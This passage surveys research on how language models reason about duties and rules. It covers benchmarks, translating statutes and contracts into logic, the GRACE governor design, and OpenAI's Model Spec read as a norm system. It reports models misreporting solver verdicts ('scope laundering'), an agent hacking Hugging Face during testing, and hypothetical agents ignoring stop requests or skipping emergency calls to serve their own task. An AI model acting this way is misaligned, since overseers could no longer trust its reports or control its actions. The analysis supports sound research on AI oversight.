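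The same question of standards arises in the 480 problems with two premises. In one, first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student. Ozeki and colleagues count it as an error to conclude that Mia has no duty to submit them, because another rule might require it. Models did especially poorly on this pattern. But defeasible deontic logic refutes the duty if no other rule for it applies. A model that treats the rules in the prompt as complete would also answer that Mia has no duty, so a test should specify whether they are complete.

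To test whether duties are harder for models than other subjects, Ozeki and colleagues wrote parallel problems about knowledge, such as the step from "it is certain" to "it is possible". On the eight single-premise patterns that both sets share, GPT-4o scored 94% for knowledge and 91% for duties. Its overall score on the single-premise duty problems was lower, at 84%, because they include three disputed patterns that the knowledge problems leave out.

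### Believable and absurd content

Ozeki and colleagues varied the content of problems to test whether it affects how well models judge validity, which depends only on logical form. GPT-4o scored 94% on problems that fit common sense, 72% on problems that contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and 87% on problems with nonsense words. The common-sense set has no problems of the letter type, which GPT-4o found hardest. Without those problems, the scores are 94%, 77% and 90.5%, so most of the gap between the common-sense and contradictory problems remains.

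In the paper's detailed results, Phi-4 scored 88% on believable content and 76% on content that contradicts common sense. The paper nonetheless describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on the second kind, so two entries in the summary table are probably swapped.

People often write a rule down precisely when common sense would not supply it. A model that reasons less reliably about surprising rules is therefore more likely to make mistakes when the written rule is most needed.

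### Checking for violations

In the *selection task*, a classic psychology experiment, people decide what to check to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. For example, the rule might be "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Four cards, each describing a different case, read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", and the other side of each card gives the missing information. You need to turn over only "blood" and "no gloves", because the other two cards can't reveal a violation.

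*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 problems about duties and 80 about descriptive rules, such as the rule that a card with an odd number on its front has a capital letter on its back. Fewer than 10% of people solve the descriptive version. In the March 2026 results, every model did better on duties, by 5 to 41 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Without examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 100% of the duty problems and 70% of the descriptive ones, while Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% and 12.5%.

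These results do not show that models have a special ability to reason about duties. The descriptive rules pair numbers and letters arbitrarily, whereas nurses and gloves are a familiar pairing. That familiarity could explain the difference as well as the word "must" does.

Some models erred by choosing the cards that the rule mentions. The model gpt-oss-20b needlessly checked the card showing compliance in 52.5% of cases when a rule required something, as with the gloves, but in only 7.5% when the rule prohibited something. A prohibition mentions the card that can reveal a violation, so choosing the mentioned card is then correct. The larger gpt-oss-120b made no such errors on duties.

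### The effect of "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that words of obligation can lead a model to identify duties where people see none. They took sentences about everyday behaviour that express no duty and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". In June 2025, GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as "deontic" and 98% of the altered ones.

Some of this effect may come from the question the models were asked, since a linguist could reasonably call "You must bring an umbrella" deontic even if nobody has a duty to bring one. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost never said yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Some other models still said yes more often when the words were present.

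They also compared GPT-4o with people, on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday behaviour | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday behaviour, with "must" or similar | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Duties | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Duties, with "must" or similar | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The words influence people too, but much less. The third row is at least as worrying as the second, because GPT-4o rarely identified a duty unless one of the words was present. Many real duties arise without them, as when someone says "I'll bring the car back by noon."

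Giving the models four solved examples and asking them to reason reduced the bias. On average, six models classified 28% of altered everyday sentences as duties, down from 88%, and still recognised 95% of real duties. In another test, Park and colleagues described 110 situations in which someone could not fulfil an obligation and asked whether compliance was still mandatory. The added words made no consistent difference to the answers. The bias may therefore affect how models label sentences more than how they reason about a conflict.

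In *The Deontic Gap*, an August preprint, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found that language models write "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people do. They counted the words without checking whether each use expressed a duty.

Models can also misread permissions in real documents. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small Mistral model classified the rules of institutional policies with 87% accuracy, but it labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. The paper attributes this to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. But some models made similar errors on Ozeki and colleagues' plainly worded sentences. Llama 3.3 70B inferred a duty not to do something from permission not to do it in 30% of cases and Phi-4 in 33%, while GPT-4o never did.

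### Applying statutes to cases

A model that handles single steps well still has to find the relevant rule in a long document and match it to the facts. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks based on US tax law, airline baggage policies, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into a program in the logic-programming language Prolog, and the program then computes the answer.

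The table gives the best score on the hardest cases in April 2026 among eight general-purpose models, including o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The others show macro-F1, which averages performance over the two possible answers. Random guessing scores about 50 if both answers are equally common.

| Task | Hard cases | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog with examples |
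|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate tax | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 33.1 |
| Calculate baggage fees | 80 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 90.8 |
| Judge a claim about tax | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Predict an immigration appeal | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Answer a housing question | 78 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |

Writing Prolog helped models greatly with baggage fees, but only when the prompt contained solved examples. All the baggage cases use the same policy, so an example program probably contains a correct translation of many of the rules. Direct answers were better for claims about tax. GPT-5.2-Codex, a specialised coding model, scored 45.8% and 95.5% on the two calculations, slightly better than the general models. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the tax calculations and sometimes made them worse.

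These scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary cases, because Dou and colleagues selected hard ones. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Prolog for every task and kept the cases where at least one attempt failed. This also biases the comparison with direct answers against Prolog. Selecting failures tends to pick up mislabelled cases too, although people reviewed the cases to remove noisy and ambiguous ones.

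The error analysis covers cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time they wrote Prolog. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations without examples, 52% came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as a mistaken filing status. Prolog cannot correct either kind of error, because the program uses the rule and facts the model gives it.

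A faulty program can also give the correct final answer. DeonticBench includes reference programs that o3 wrote and that Dou and colleagues accepted if they ran without errors and gave the right answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines one that confirms a couple's tax of $7,208 on an income of $42,876. The program's rules for three tax brackets check only the upper limit on income, so it also derives two other amounts and would presumably have confirmed a false claim that the tax was either of them.

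### Searching the rules with tools

People rarely apply a statute after a single reading. In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put the statute in a file and let models search it with command-line tools and run calculations in Python. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. Most open-weight models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%. But the largest model in that family, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%, the best result.

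The paper attributes the declines to weaker judgement. Timeouts, which counted as wrong answers, also contributed. Open-weight models ran out of time in about a quarter of the trials with these tools.

The test set-up can affect scores as much as the choice of model. When it answered directly, GPT-5.1 scored 15.9% on the hard tax calculations in the April paper and 54.3% in the June paper. So a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one understands rules better than the other.

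### Judging a case and following a rule

*DAR* distinguishes between reasoning about a case from the outside, which DeonticBench tests, and operating within a system of rules. A model may correctly calculate that a passenger owes a baggage fee, yet waive the fee if the passenger complains while it is handling the booking. Researchers have to test this directly by having the model handle the booking and recording what it does. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a model will comply. A low score is more informative, because an agent that misjudges what a rule requires can follow it only by luck.

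## Translating written norms into deontic logic

When a model answers a DeonticBench question by writing Prolog, it translates the rules again for each case. With a norm base, people can translate the rules once, correct the result and reuse it. Until recently, experts had to write norm bases by hand. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that experience from large projects suggests a skilled coder can translate only four or five pages a day and risks burning out. They tested whether language models could translate legal text into defeasible deontic logic, which is built for rules with exceptions.

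### One clause and its translations

The text was the section on complaints in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Under one clause, a phone company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the company has complied with one of three other clauses, (c), (d) or (e). A correct translation has five rules:

- r1: complaint ⇒ O(¬close)
- r2: complaint, consent ⇒ P(close)
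- r3: complaint, complied_c ⇒ P(close)
- r4 and r5: the same as r3, for clauses (d) and (e)

An early version of the prompt led a model to write the obligation `complaint, consent ⇒ O(close)` instead of r2. Another translation left out r1. The table shows the verdicts, assuming the exceptions outrank r1.

| Translation | The customer consents | No consent, and no other exception applies |
|---|---|---|
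| Correct | The company may close the complaint | It must not close it |
| Obligation in r2 | It must close it | It must not close it |
| r1 missing | It may close it | It may close it, because no rule forbids this |

Under the obligation in r2, a company that kept a complaint open to finish investigating would be in violation as soon as the customer agreed to close it. A theorem prover would derive this violation by valid inference.

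A third translation made the prohibition apply only if the customer had not consented and the company had not complied with any of the other clauses. Horner and colleagues call these conditions unnecessary. They can also do harm, because in this logic the rule applies only if the facts state that the customer did not consent. A company that never asked for consent could therefore close the complaint.

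Horner and colleagues left the ranking of rules for future work because the text they translated seldom needed it. Without a ranking, closing a complaint with consent is only weakly permitted. *PolicyKG* records which rules override others but leaves reasoning about them to other software.

### How well the models translated

Horner and colleagues split the code into short passages and tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their best prompt contained three solved examples and instructions to name the basic statements, arrange them into if-then rules, identify the obligations and permissions, and then write out the logic.

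They first checked whether a translation covered the whole passage. They then checked whether each rule had valid syntax, the correct meaning, the correct obligation or permission, appropriate conditions, and clear and consistent names. A rule that failed one of these five checks also failed the remaining ones. The translation's score was the average share of the five checks that its rules passed, halved if it did not cover the whole passage.

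This method can give a flawed translation a high score. The translation with the wrong obligation in r2 would score 88%, since the other four rules are perfect and r2 passes two of its five questions. Horner and colleagues also used a stricter score that counts only perfect translations, which is more relevant to anyone who plans to rely on the rules.

They also compared the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages wrote 45 rules. Of these, 36 (80%) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, covering 69% of the experts' rules. Without extra training, o3 also matched 36 but wrote 57 rules. In these tests, the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly.

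The comparison penalises models for correct rules that the experts omitted. For example, the code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment, a duty that some models included but the experts did not. However, Horner and colleagues improved the prompt after seeing errors in the same part of the code, so models might do worse on new text.

The models often used different names for the same thing. Where the experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another, which a prover treats as unrelated statements. References between clauses failed in a similar way. The models produced a statement meaning "the company has complied with clause (c)", but their rules for clause (c) never used it, so the exception in r3 could never apply and a company that had complied would still be forbidden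 to close the complaint. Giving the models a list of earlier names made matters worse, because they used those names where they did not belong.

Experts also differ in how they translate the same law. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A translation can therefore differ from an expert's without being wrong. Only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and courts rule only on provisions that someone disputes.

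### Tax forms

Newer models do much better on text that leaves less to interpret. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each box. Their system runs the program on sample returns and has the model rewrite any function that gives a wrong value. They then tested the finished programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen.

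With GPT-6, the programs got every return right for both 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 calculated the 2025 returns directly with web access, it got 66% right. The published percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two tests may have differed slightly. The full set of test returns ran only about 73% of the programs' branches, so the rest could still contain errors.

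Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are more concrete than statutes. Tax officials have already interpreted the law and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. The forms also consist mostly of amounts to fill in, so the model doesn't have to classify sentences as duties or permissions, or identify which rule is the exception.

### Choosing the logic

A designer also has to decide which logic to translate into. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, made the logic a setting in a system that checks a model's explanations. Each of their 103 cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation in English. The model translates all three into logic, and the prover Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the step that failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

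The LogiKEy framework allows switching logics without changing the prover. The comparison covered first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, and three deontic logics: standard deontic logic, Åqvist's dyadic logic (which ranks worlds from best to worst), and Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached an explanation that the prover accepted.

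| Type of case | Cases | First-order | Standard deontic | Åqvist | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Common sense | 10 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 71% | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Obligation, possibility and related notions | 24 | 46% | 92% | 58% | 63% |
| Ethics, mainly medical | 47 | 13% | 77% | 38% | 83% |
| All | 103 | 40% | 78% | 51% | 75% |

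First-order logic did best on common sense and worst on ethics. It treats "is a reason for" as an ordinary relation with no built-in connection to duty, so the model has to supply every connection itself. Standard deontic logic had the highest overall score with both GPT-4o and the second model, an early version of DeepSeek. The cases mostly concern principles, exceptions and conflicts, and few seem to involve duties that arise when another duty is violated, so this score does not remove the paradoxes. Carmo and Jones's logic led on ethics by only three cases, and with DeepSeek, standard deontic logic led by one.

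These figures show how often a model found an explanation that the logic accepts, but the explanation may not be good. In one case, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to give it. Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof, after GPT-4o added the principle that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This principle contains the moral judgement that the explanation was supposed to justify. The proof is still useful because it shows a reader which principle to question, but the prover would also accept the opposite principle if it led to the stated conclusion.

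### Answers credited to a solver

Provers and similar programs can also check how a model reads a contract. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether claims followed from clauses in confidentiality agreements, contradicted them, or did neither. They used Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A claim follows from a clause if the clause and the denial of the claim cannot both be true.

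Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time when it answered directly and 75% of the time when Z3 computed the verdict from its translation. It was right 83% of the time when it wrote the formulas and then gave a verdict itself, as if it had run the solver. The other four models did worse with Z3 than when they answered directly, partly because some of their code did not work.

The 83% is less reassuring than it looks because models often reported verdicts that differed from Z3's. A model might report that a claim followed when, according to Z3, its formulas neither proved nor disproved the claim. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering* and found it in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's figure to 29%. A designer can prevent it by having ordinary software run the solver and record the result.

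The solver, Z3, is stricter than a lawyer because it uses only written premises. One agreement covers information disclosed in any form. A lawyer would take this to include speech, but Z3 cannot derive that without a premise stating that speech is a form of disclosure. Language models can supply missing premises, but they also invent some. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and surviving obligations that the clause does not contain.

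Chains of exceptions are another reason to use a solver. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that language models fail on rules of the form "A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B", and turns such chains into constraints for a solver. The solver applies the exceptions correctly if the constraints encode them correctly.

### Words that leave room for judgement

A prover rules out conclusions that do not follow from the premises, but if a premise misstates the rule or the facts, the error carries over into the conclusion. Better translation can correct some of these premises. In other cases, the text of the norm does not determine what the premise should be.

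The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of law. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, he thought a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". A hospital robot parked across a corridor plainly blocks it. If the robot stands against the wall and leaves room for a stretcher but not for two people to pass, it is unclear whether the rule against blocking the corridor applies. In the logic, "blocked" must be either true or false, so someone has to decide which it is.

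Lawmakers often leave room for interpretation on purpose, using words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to let courts judge each case, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). Defining a "reasonable" wait as five minutes would make a rule easy to compute, but it would also change the rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that much of law may never become code and proposes formalising only suitable areas, such as tax and data protection. Even data protection is only partly suitable, since the EU's law relies on words such as "appropriate" and "legitimate".

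Another option is to keep the vagueness in the program. *XAI-LAW* (2026) models a law that distinguishes robbery from snatch theft by how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. The program gives a separate answer for each degree of attachment. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user can add this fact to rule out some answers. A judge can then see which verdicts depend on the vague term, though this works only if someone can list its possible meanings.

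### Right decisions from wrong concepts

A neural network that supplies facts to a set of rules can learn the wrong concepts and still satisfy the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In their example, a network detects whether a car's camera shows a pedestrian or a red light, and a rule requires the car to stop for either. The training feedback covers only whether the decision to stop or go was right.

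Suppose it learns to report "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. Every decision is still correct, so training doesn't change this. The designer then adds an emergency rule under which the car may go through a red light if there are no pedestrians.

| What is ahead | What the network reports | Ordinary decision | Decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
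| A pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go, and hit the pedestrian |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |

No number of tests of ordinary decisions can reveal the problem. Even before the new rule, the car's explanation is wrong, since it cites a red light when the car stopped for a person. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be misleading, because it would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

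The most direct remedy is for people to label the pedestrians and lights in the training images, but this is expensive. Training on ordinary and emergency driving together would also help, since the two concepts then lead to different decisions. Marconato and colleagues consider preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling an open problem.

### Reviewing, comparing and abstaining

People can review a translation before anyone uses it, and a solver can help them find the doubtful parts. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to identify the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, then having a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In the speech example, the lawyer would answer only one question. But Wang and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 19% of cases despite their training in formal reasoning. Users may also trust a result too much because it looks formal.

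*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns against using its translations in safety-critical systems without an independent expert's approval, even if the translations pass its automatic checks.

Comparing two translations can reveal errors in either. Han and colleagues used Claude Code to compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions for 50 boxes from their tax forms with the reference versions. It proved that 43 pairs were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Opus's version was wrong in six of those pairs. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a system for law that treats every translation as possibly wrong, and cites work in other fields that reached 99% soundness by comparing several translations.

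Agreement between translations is weaker evidence when they come from the same model, because they may share a misreading. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, prove that more votes cannot remove such shared errors. Their system answers only if two readings lead to the same result, and can also check each premise against the source. In tests on contract questions with a DeepSeek model, this check removed a quarter of the wrong answers that had passed the vote, but left more questions unanswered.

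When the system abstains, it also withholds some answers it could have got right. On medical calculations, Li and colleagues reran the withheld cases on the same model without the checks. This raised overall accuracy by 14 percentage points for one model and 5 for another, but the extra answers had no certificate.

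## Explicit duties for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may act on the model's mistakes, for example by cancelling a contract that the model misread. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such an agent's duties outside the model. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) is a design for controlling almost any kind of agent, and it uses a version of Horty's default rules to reason about duties.

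### One policy or three modules

In a trained agent, a single policy has to account for both what would help with the task and what is morally acceptable. Jahn and colleagues call this *flattening* and blame it for four problems. Nobody can see the grounds for a decision. Implicit constraints tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. The people affected have no specific point at which to challenge a decision. A safety check has to cover the whole policy, because the policy has no separate parts to test.

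They also argue that usefulness, morality and law involve different kinds of "ought", which a single procedure cannot easily combine, though utilitarians would disagree. The Andersons' care robot ETHEL casts doubt on part of their diagnosis, because it ranks charging its batteries and fetching a nurse by the same principle, whose clauses anyone can read. The opacity therefore seems to come from storing a policy in a neural network, not from combining usefulness with morality. Their argument about testing is stronger, since people can check a separate set of duties without running the agent.

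GRACE divides each decision among three modules:

- The *Moral Module* picks out the morally relevant facts and uses explicit rules to derive which types of action are permissible.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original agent. It chooses the action that best serves the task within those types.
- The *Guard* checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not belong to a permissible type.

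The Guard is needed partly because duties are more abstract than the actions an agent can take. A duty might require the agent to report a risk of harm, while its available actions are things like dialing a number. In Pac-Man, constitutive norms connected the two by counting a move north as eating a ghost. Whether a phone call counts as reporting a risk depends on who answers and what the agent tells them.

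### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant, adding that they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with two rules, where X can be any piece of information or any wish:

- *Privacy:* if X is sensitive information, protect X.
- *Wishes:* if the patient explicitly wishes for X, follow that wish.

The wishes rule has priority. The rules contain variables, so one privacy rule covers every piece of information, whereas SPINdle's logic requires a separate copy for each piece.

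A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. GRACE responds as follows:

1. The Moral Module classifies his location as sensitive. Only the privacy rule applies, so the assistant must protect the location.
2. The Decision-Making Module cannot send effective help without disclosing where he is, so it does nothing.
3. The Guard finds that doing nothing discloses nothing, and allows it.
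4. A *moral adviser*, who could be a human overseer or a committee of experts, objects. The feedback states what the assistant did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk) and why (the harm was foreseeable).
5. The Moral Module checks whether it had permitted reporting. It had not, so the fault lies in its rules. It adds a *harm* rule, "if harm X is foreseeable, report X", and ranks it above every rule that applied in this case, which here means only privacy.

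If the Moral Module had permitted reporting, it would instead have passed the complaint to the other two modules, because one chose the wrong action and the other failed to stop it.

The example overstates the problem, since the privacy rule would not stop the assistant from talking to the patient and urging him to get help. But it does illustrate a weakness of prohibitions, which is that an agent can usually satisfy them by doing nothing.

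Now suppose the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply.

| Rules | Do they conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and wishes | No | Neither defeats the other |
| Privacy and harm | Yes | Harm has priority, so the privacy rule gives way |
| Wishes and harm | Yes | Neither has priority, so both remain |

The assistant may therefore either report the risk or respect the patient's wish. In the example, the Decision-Making Module selects a call because that best fits its goal of providing therapy. The Guard then checks the number and might block the call if the number is not an emergency line.

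The hardest moral question in this case is whether to override the patient's wish for the sake of his safety. The Moral Module leaves this choice to the learned agent that GRACE is supposed to constrain. Jahn and colleagues point out that this agent can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work. But the agent also has its own task to consider, and an assistant trained to keep patients using an app might decide not to make the call.

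The adviser could rank harm above wishes, but that order would then apply to every foreseeable harm. If another patient said he would drink too much at a party and asked the assistant to tell nobody, the assistant would have to report him. If the adviser objected that it should have respected his wish, the Moral Module could not also rank wishes above harm, because the order would then contain a circle. The adviser would have to give a narrower reason, such as "he asked for privacy and the harm is slight". GRACE allows combined reasons, so it can learn this fourth rule. But this is still Ross's problem with fixed orders, and the system learns each refinement only after a case has gone wrong.

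### What exists so far

Lisa Dargasz, a member of the team, has written two proof-of-concept programs, one applying GRACE to reinforcement learning and the other to language models. The team is developing a full open-source version. The therapy assistant is only a worked example, and the paper reports no measurements of how often the modules make mistakes or how much the constraints reduce an agent's usefulness. The team plans to measure both, and to study whether real overseers can supply the kind of feedback GRACE needs. It has also left for later the exact language for describing types of action and a method for building the Guard automatically from those descriptions, both of which any formal guarantee would depend on.

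Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) object in *Mechanical Conscience* that systems of this kind judge single actions or short plans, whereas harm can build up over a series of acceptable steps. For example, an assistant might reveal a patient's street, age and employer in three separate messages that identify him only when combined. The objection applies more to GRACE's worked example, where the Guard checks a single call, than to its design, whose action types can describe long sequences. Batzorig and colleagues propose a filter that adds up weighted violations over time and corrects the agent's actions accordingly. This addresses gradual harm, but someone again has to choose the weights.

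### Does a norm base have to be complete in advance?

Jahn and colleagues criticise systems such as the Pac-Man supervisor for needing a fixed set of rules that captures the full moral complexity of a situation from the start. They think such a rule set is hardly possible, especially for general-purpose AI.

A defender can reply that the Pac-Man norm base was also incomplete, and that Neufeld and colleagues added a rule when they found a gap. Defeasible rules are designed for people who cannot list every exception in advance.

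GRACE also begins with written rules, and the therapy example shows how important they are. A designer who had consulted a therapist would probably have included the harm rule before the first patient arrived. Keeping rules fixed between reviews also has an advantage, because a rule added after one complaint immediately applies to every other patient. Someone should test such a rule on past cases first.

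GRACE adds a procedure for revision, which specifies the form of a complaint and how to find the module at fault. A designer could attach the same procedure to an ordinary norm base. The criticism is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, since nobody can foresee every situation its users will bring to it. But no adviser can review every situation either, and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rules are only as good as the feedback.

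### The Model Spec as a norm system

Developers of language models also write down duties, mostly in ordinary English. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The structure of its October 2025 edition resembles a defeasible theory (OpenAI, 2025).

| In the Model Spec | In a norm system |
|---|---|
| Five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user, guideline | A superiority relation |
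| A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level | A further priority between rules |
| Root rules, which no message can override | Strict rules |
| User-level defaults, which users or developers can override explicitly | Defeasible rules with express exceptions |
| Guidelines, which the context can also override | Defeasible rules with implied exceptions |
| Quoted text and tool results, which have no authority unless a higher instruction gives it to them | Facts, which can count as instructions only under a further rule |

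In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to give a pupil hints instead of the full solution, and the pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. In defeasible deontic logic, the developer's rule yields O(¬solve), the pupil's yields O(solve), and the developer's rule has priority. A theorem prover would then derive the Spec's verdict that the model should keep giving hints.

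Another example is harder to formalise. A developer describes the model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The developer has not forbidden any topic, so the literal instructions at least weakly permit an answer. According to the Spec, however, the request violates the spirit of the developer's instructions, and the model should steer the user back to cooking. A prover could reach this verdict only if someone added a rule about other topics, whereas the Spec relies on the model to work out the developer's intention.

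The Model Spec also says that the model should not let a user's moral arguments change how it interprets a higher-level rule, even if the user claims that thousands of people will die. This limit on what the model may consider resembles Horty's exclusionary reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. The model therefore has no general duty of beneficence like Ross's to weigh against its instructions.

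OpenAI's Model Spec handles side effects with something like Ross's weighing of prima facie duties. The model should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, keep its actions proportionate to the task, and balance these aims against finishing quickly and well. OpenAI says such lists of considerations help in grey areas where no single mechanical rule applies.

OpenAI's Model Spec resembles a norm system only in its text. OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour the Spec describes, rather than using a theorem prover to derive their actions from it. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it is written mainly for people.

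The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, which should help models exercise judgement where their instructions give no guidance. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but one change affects the logic. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), controlling side effects has moved from a root-level duty to a user-level one. If the levels work as before, a strict rule has become a default that users and developers can override.

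Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this "constitution" as a set of written principles that guide a model's behaviour and make its values more transparent. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the constitution's emphasis on character. That emphasis is closer to Ross, who stated what matters and left the verdict to judgement. Jahn and colleagues object that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, applies its principles through opaque neural reasoning. Models apply the Spec's rules in the same opaque way, however precisely OpenAI words them.

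### Conflicts and gaps in the rules

A ranking of rules can have flaws that are visible in its text. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that in an earlier edition, whoever occupied the top level, then called "platform", could change the other rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company renamed this level "root" in September 2025 and placed it above system messages, which previously had the same authority. Root instructions can now come only from the Spec and its detailed policies.

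The 2025 edition tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. This works when both are prohibitions, as most root rules are, but it can fail when one requires action. For example, an agent must ensure that any agents it delegates work to obey a request to stop, and in the 2025 edition it also had a root-level duty to minimise irreversible side effects. Suppose one of those agents ignores a request to stop while updating a database, and shutting it down would permanently damage the data. If the delegating agent does nothing, the other keeps working and the duty to stop it remains unfulfilled.

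The rule about later messages cannot settle a conflict between two sections of the Spec at the same level, since neither is a later message. OpenAI tries to resolve some of these conflicts in the text, for instance by explaining that a model should be warm and polite but should not tell white lies. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many examples in the 2026 edition have answers that several considerations already support, so they give no guidance in difficult cases. This matters because, as the Andersons' method shows, a case in which every duty favours the same action provides no evidence about which duty is weightier.

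OpenAI has published a test, Model Spec Evals, which uses a few scenarios to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that its models have improved over time, though a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules. The test measures how well models follow the Spec. It would reveal a conflict between two of the Spec's rules only if a scenario happened to involve both.

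Duties after a violation are another possible gap. The 2025 edition's section on scope requires an agent to ask for approval before going beyond what the user has agreed to. The section on side effects recommends backups and a record of completed actions, in case a plan fails. Neither section states what an agent must do once it has already exceeded its scope. In defeasible deontic logic, a designer could add this with three rules:

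- task ⇒ O(¬outside)
- O(¬outside), outside ⇒ O(stop)
- O(¬outside), outside ⇒ O(report)

Separate rules are better here than a compensation chain, because reporting a break-in does not make up for it. Infobae reports that the 2026 edition adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, so it may cover some of this.

### When instructions are silent

According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. One possible interpretation uses the distinction between weak and strong permission. If an agent's task instructions do not mention other companies' computers, breaking into them is weakly permitted under those instructions but not strongly permitted, because nothing expressly allows it. An agent that treats everything its instructions do not forbid as allowed would not distinguish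 between the two kinds of permission.

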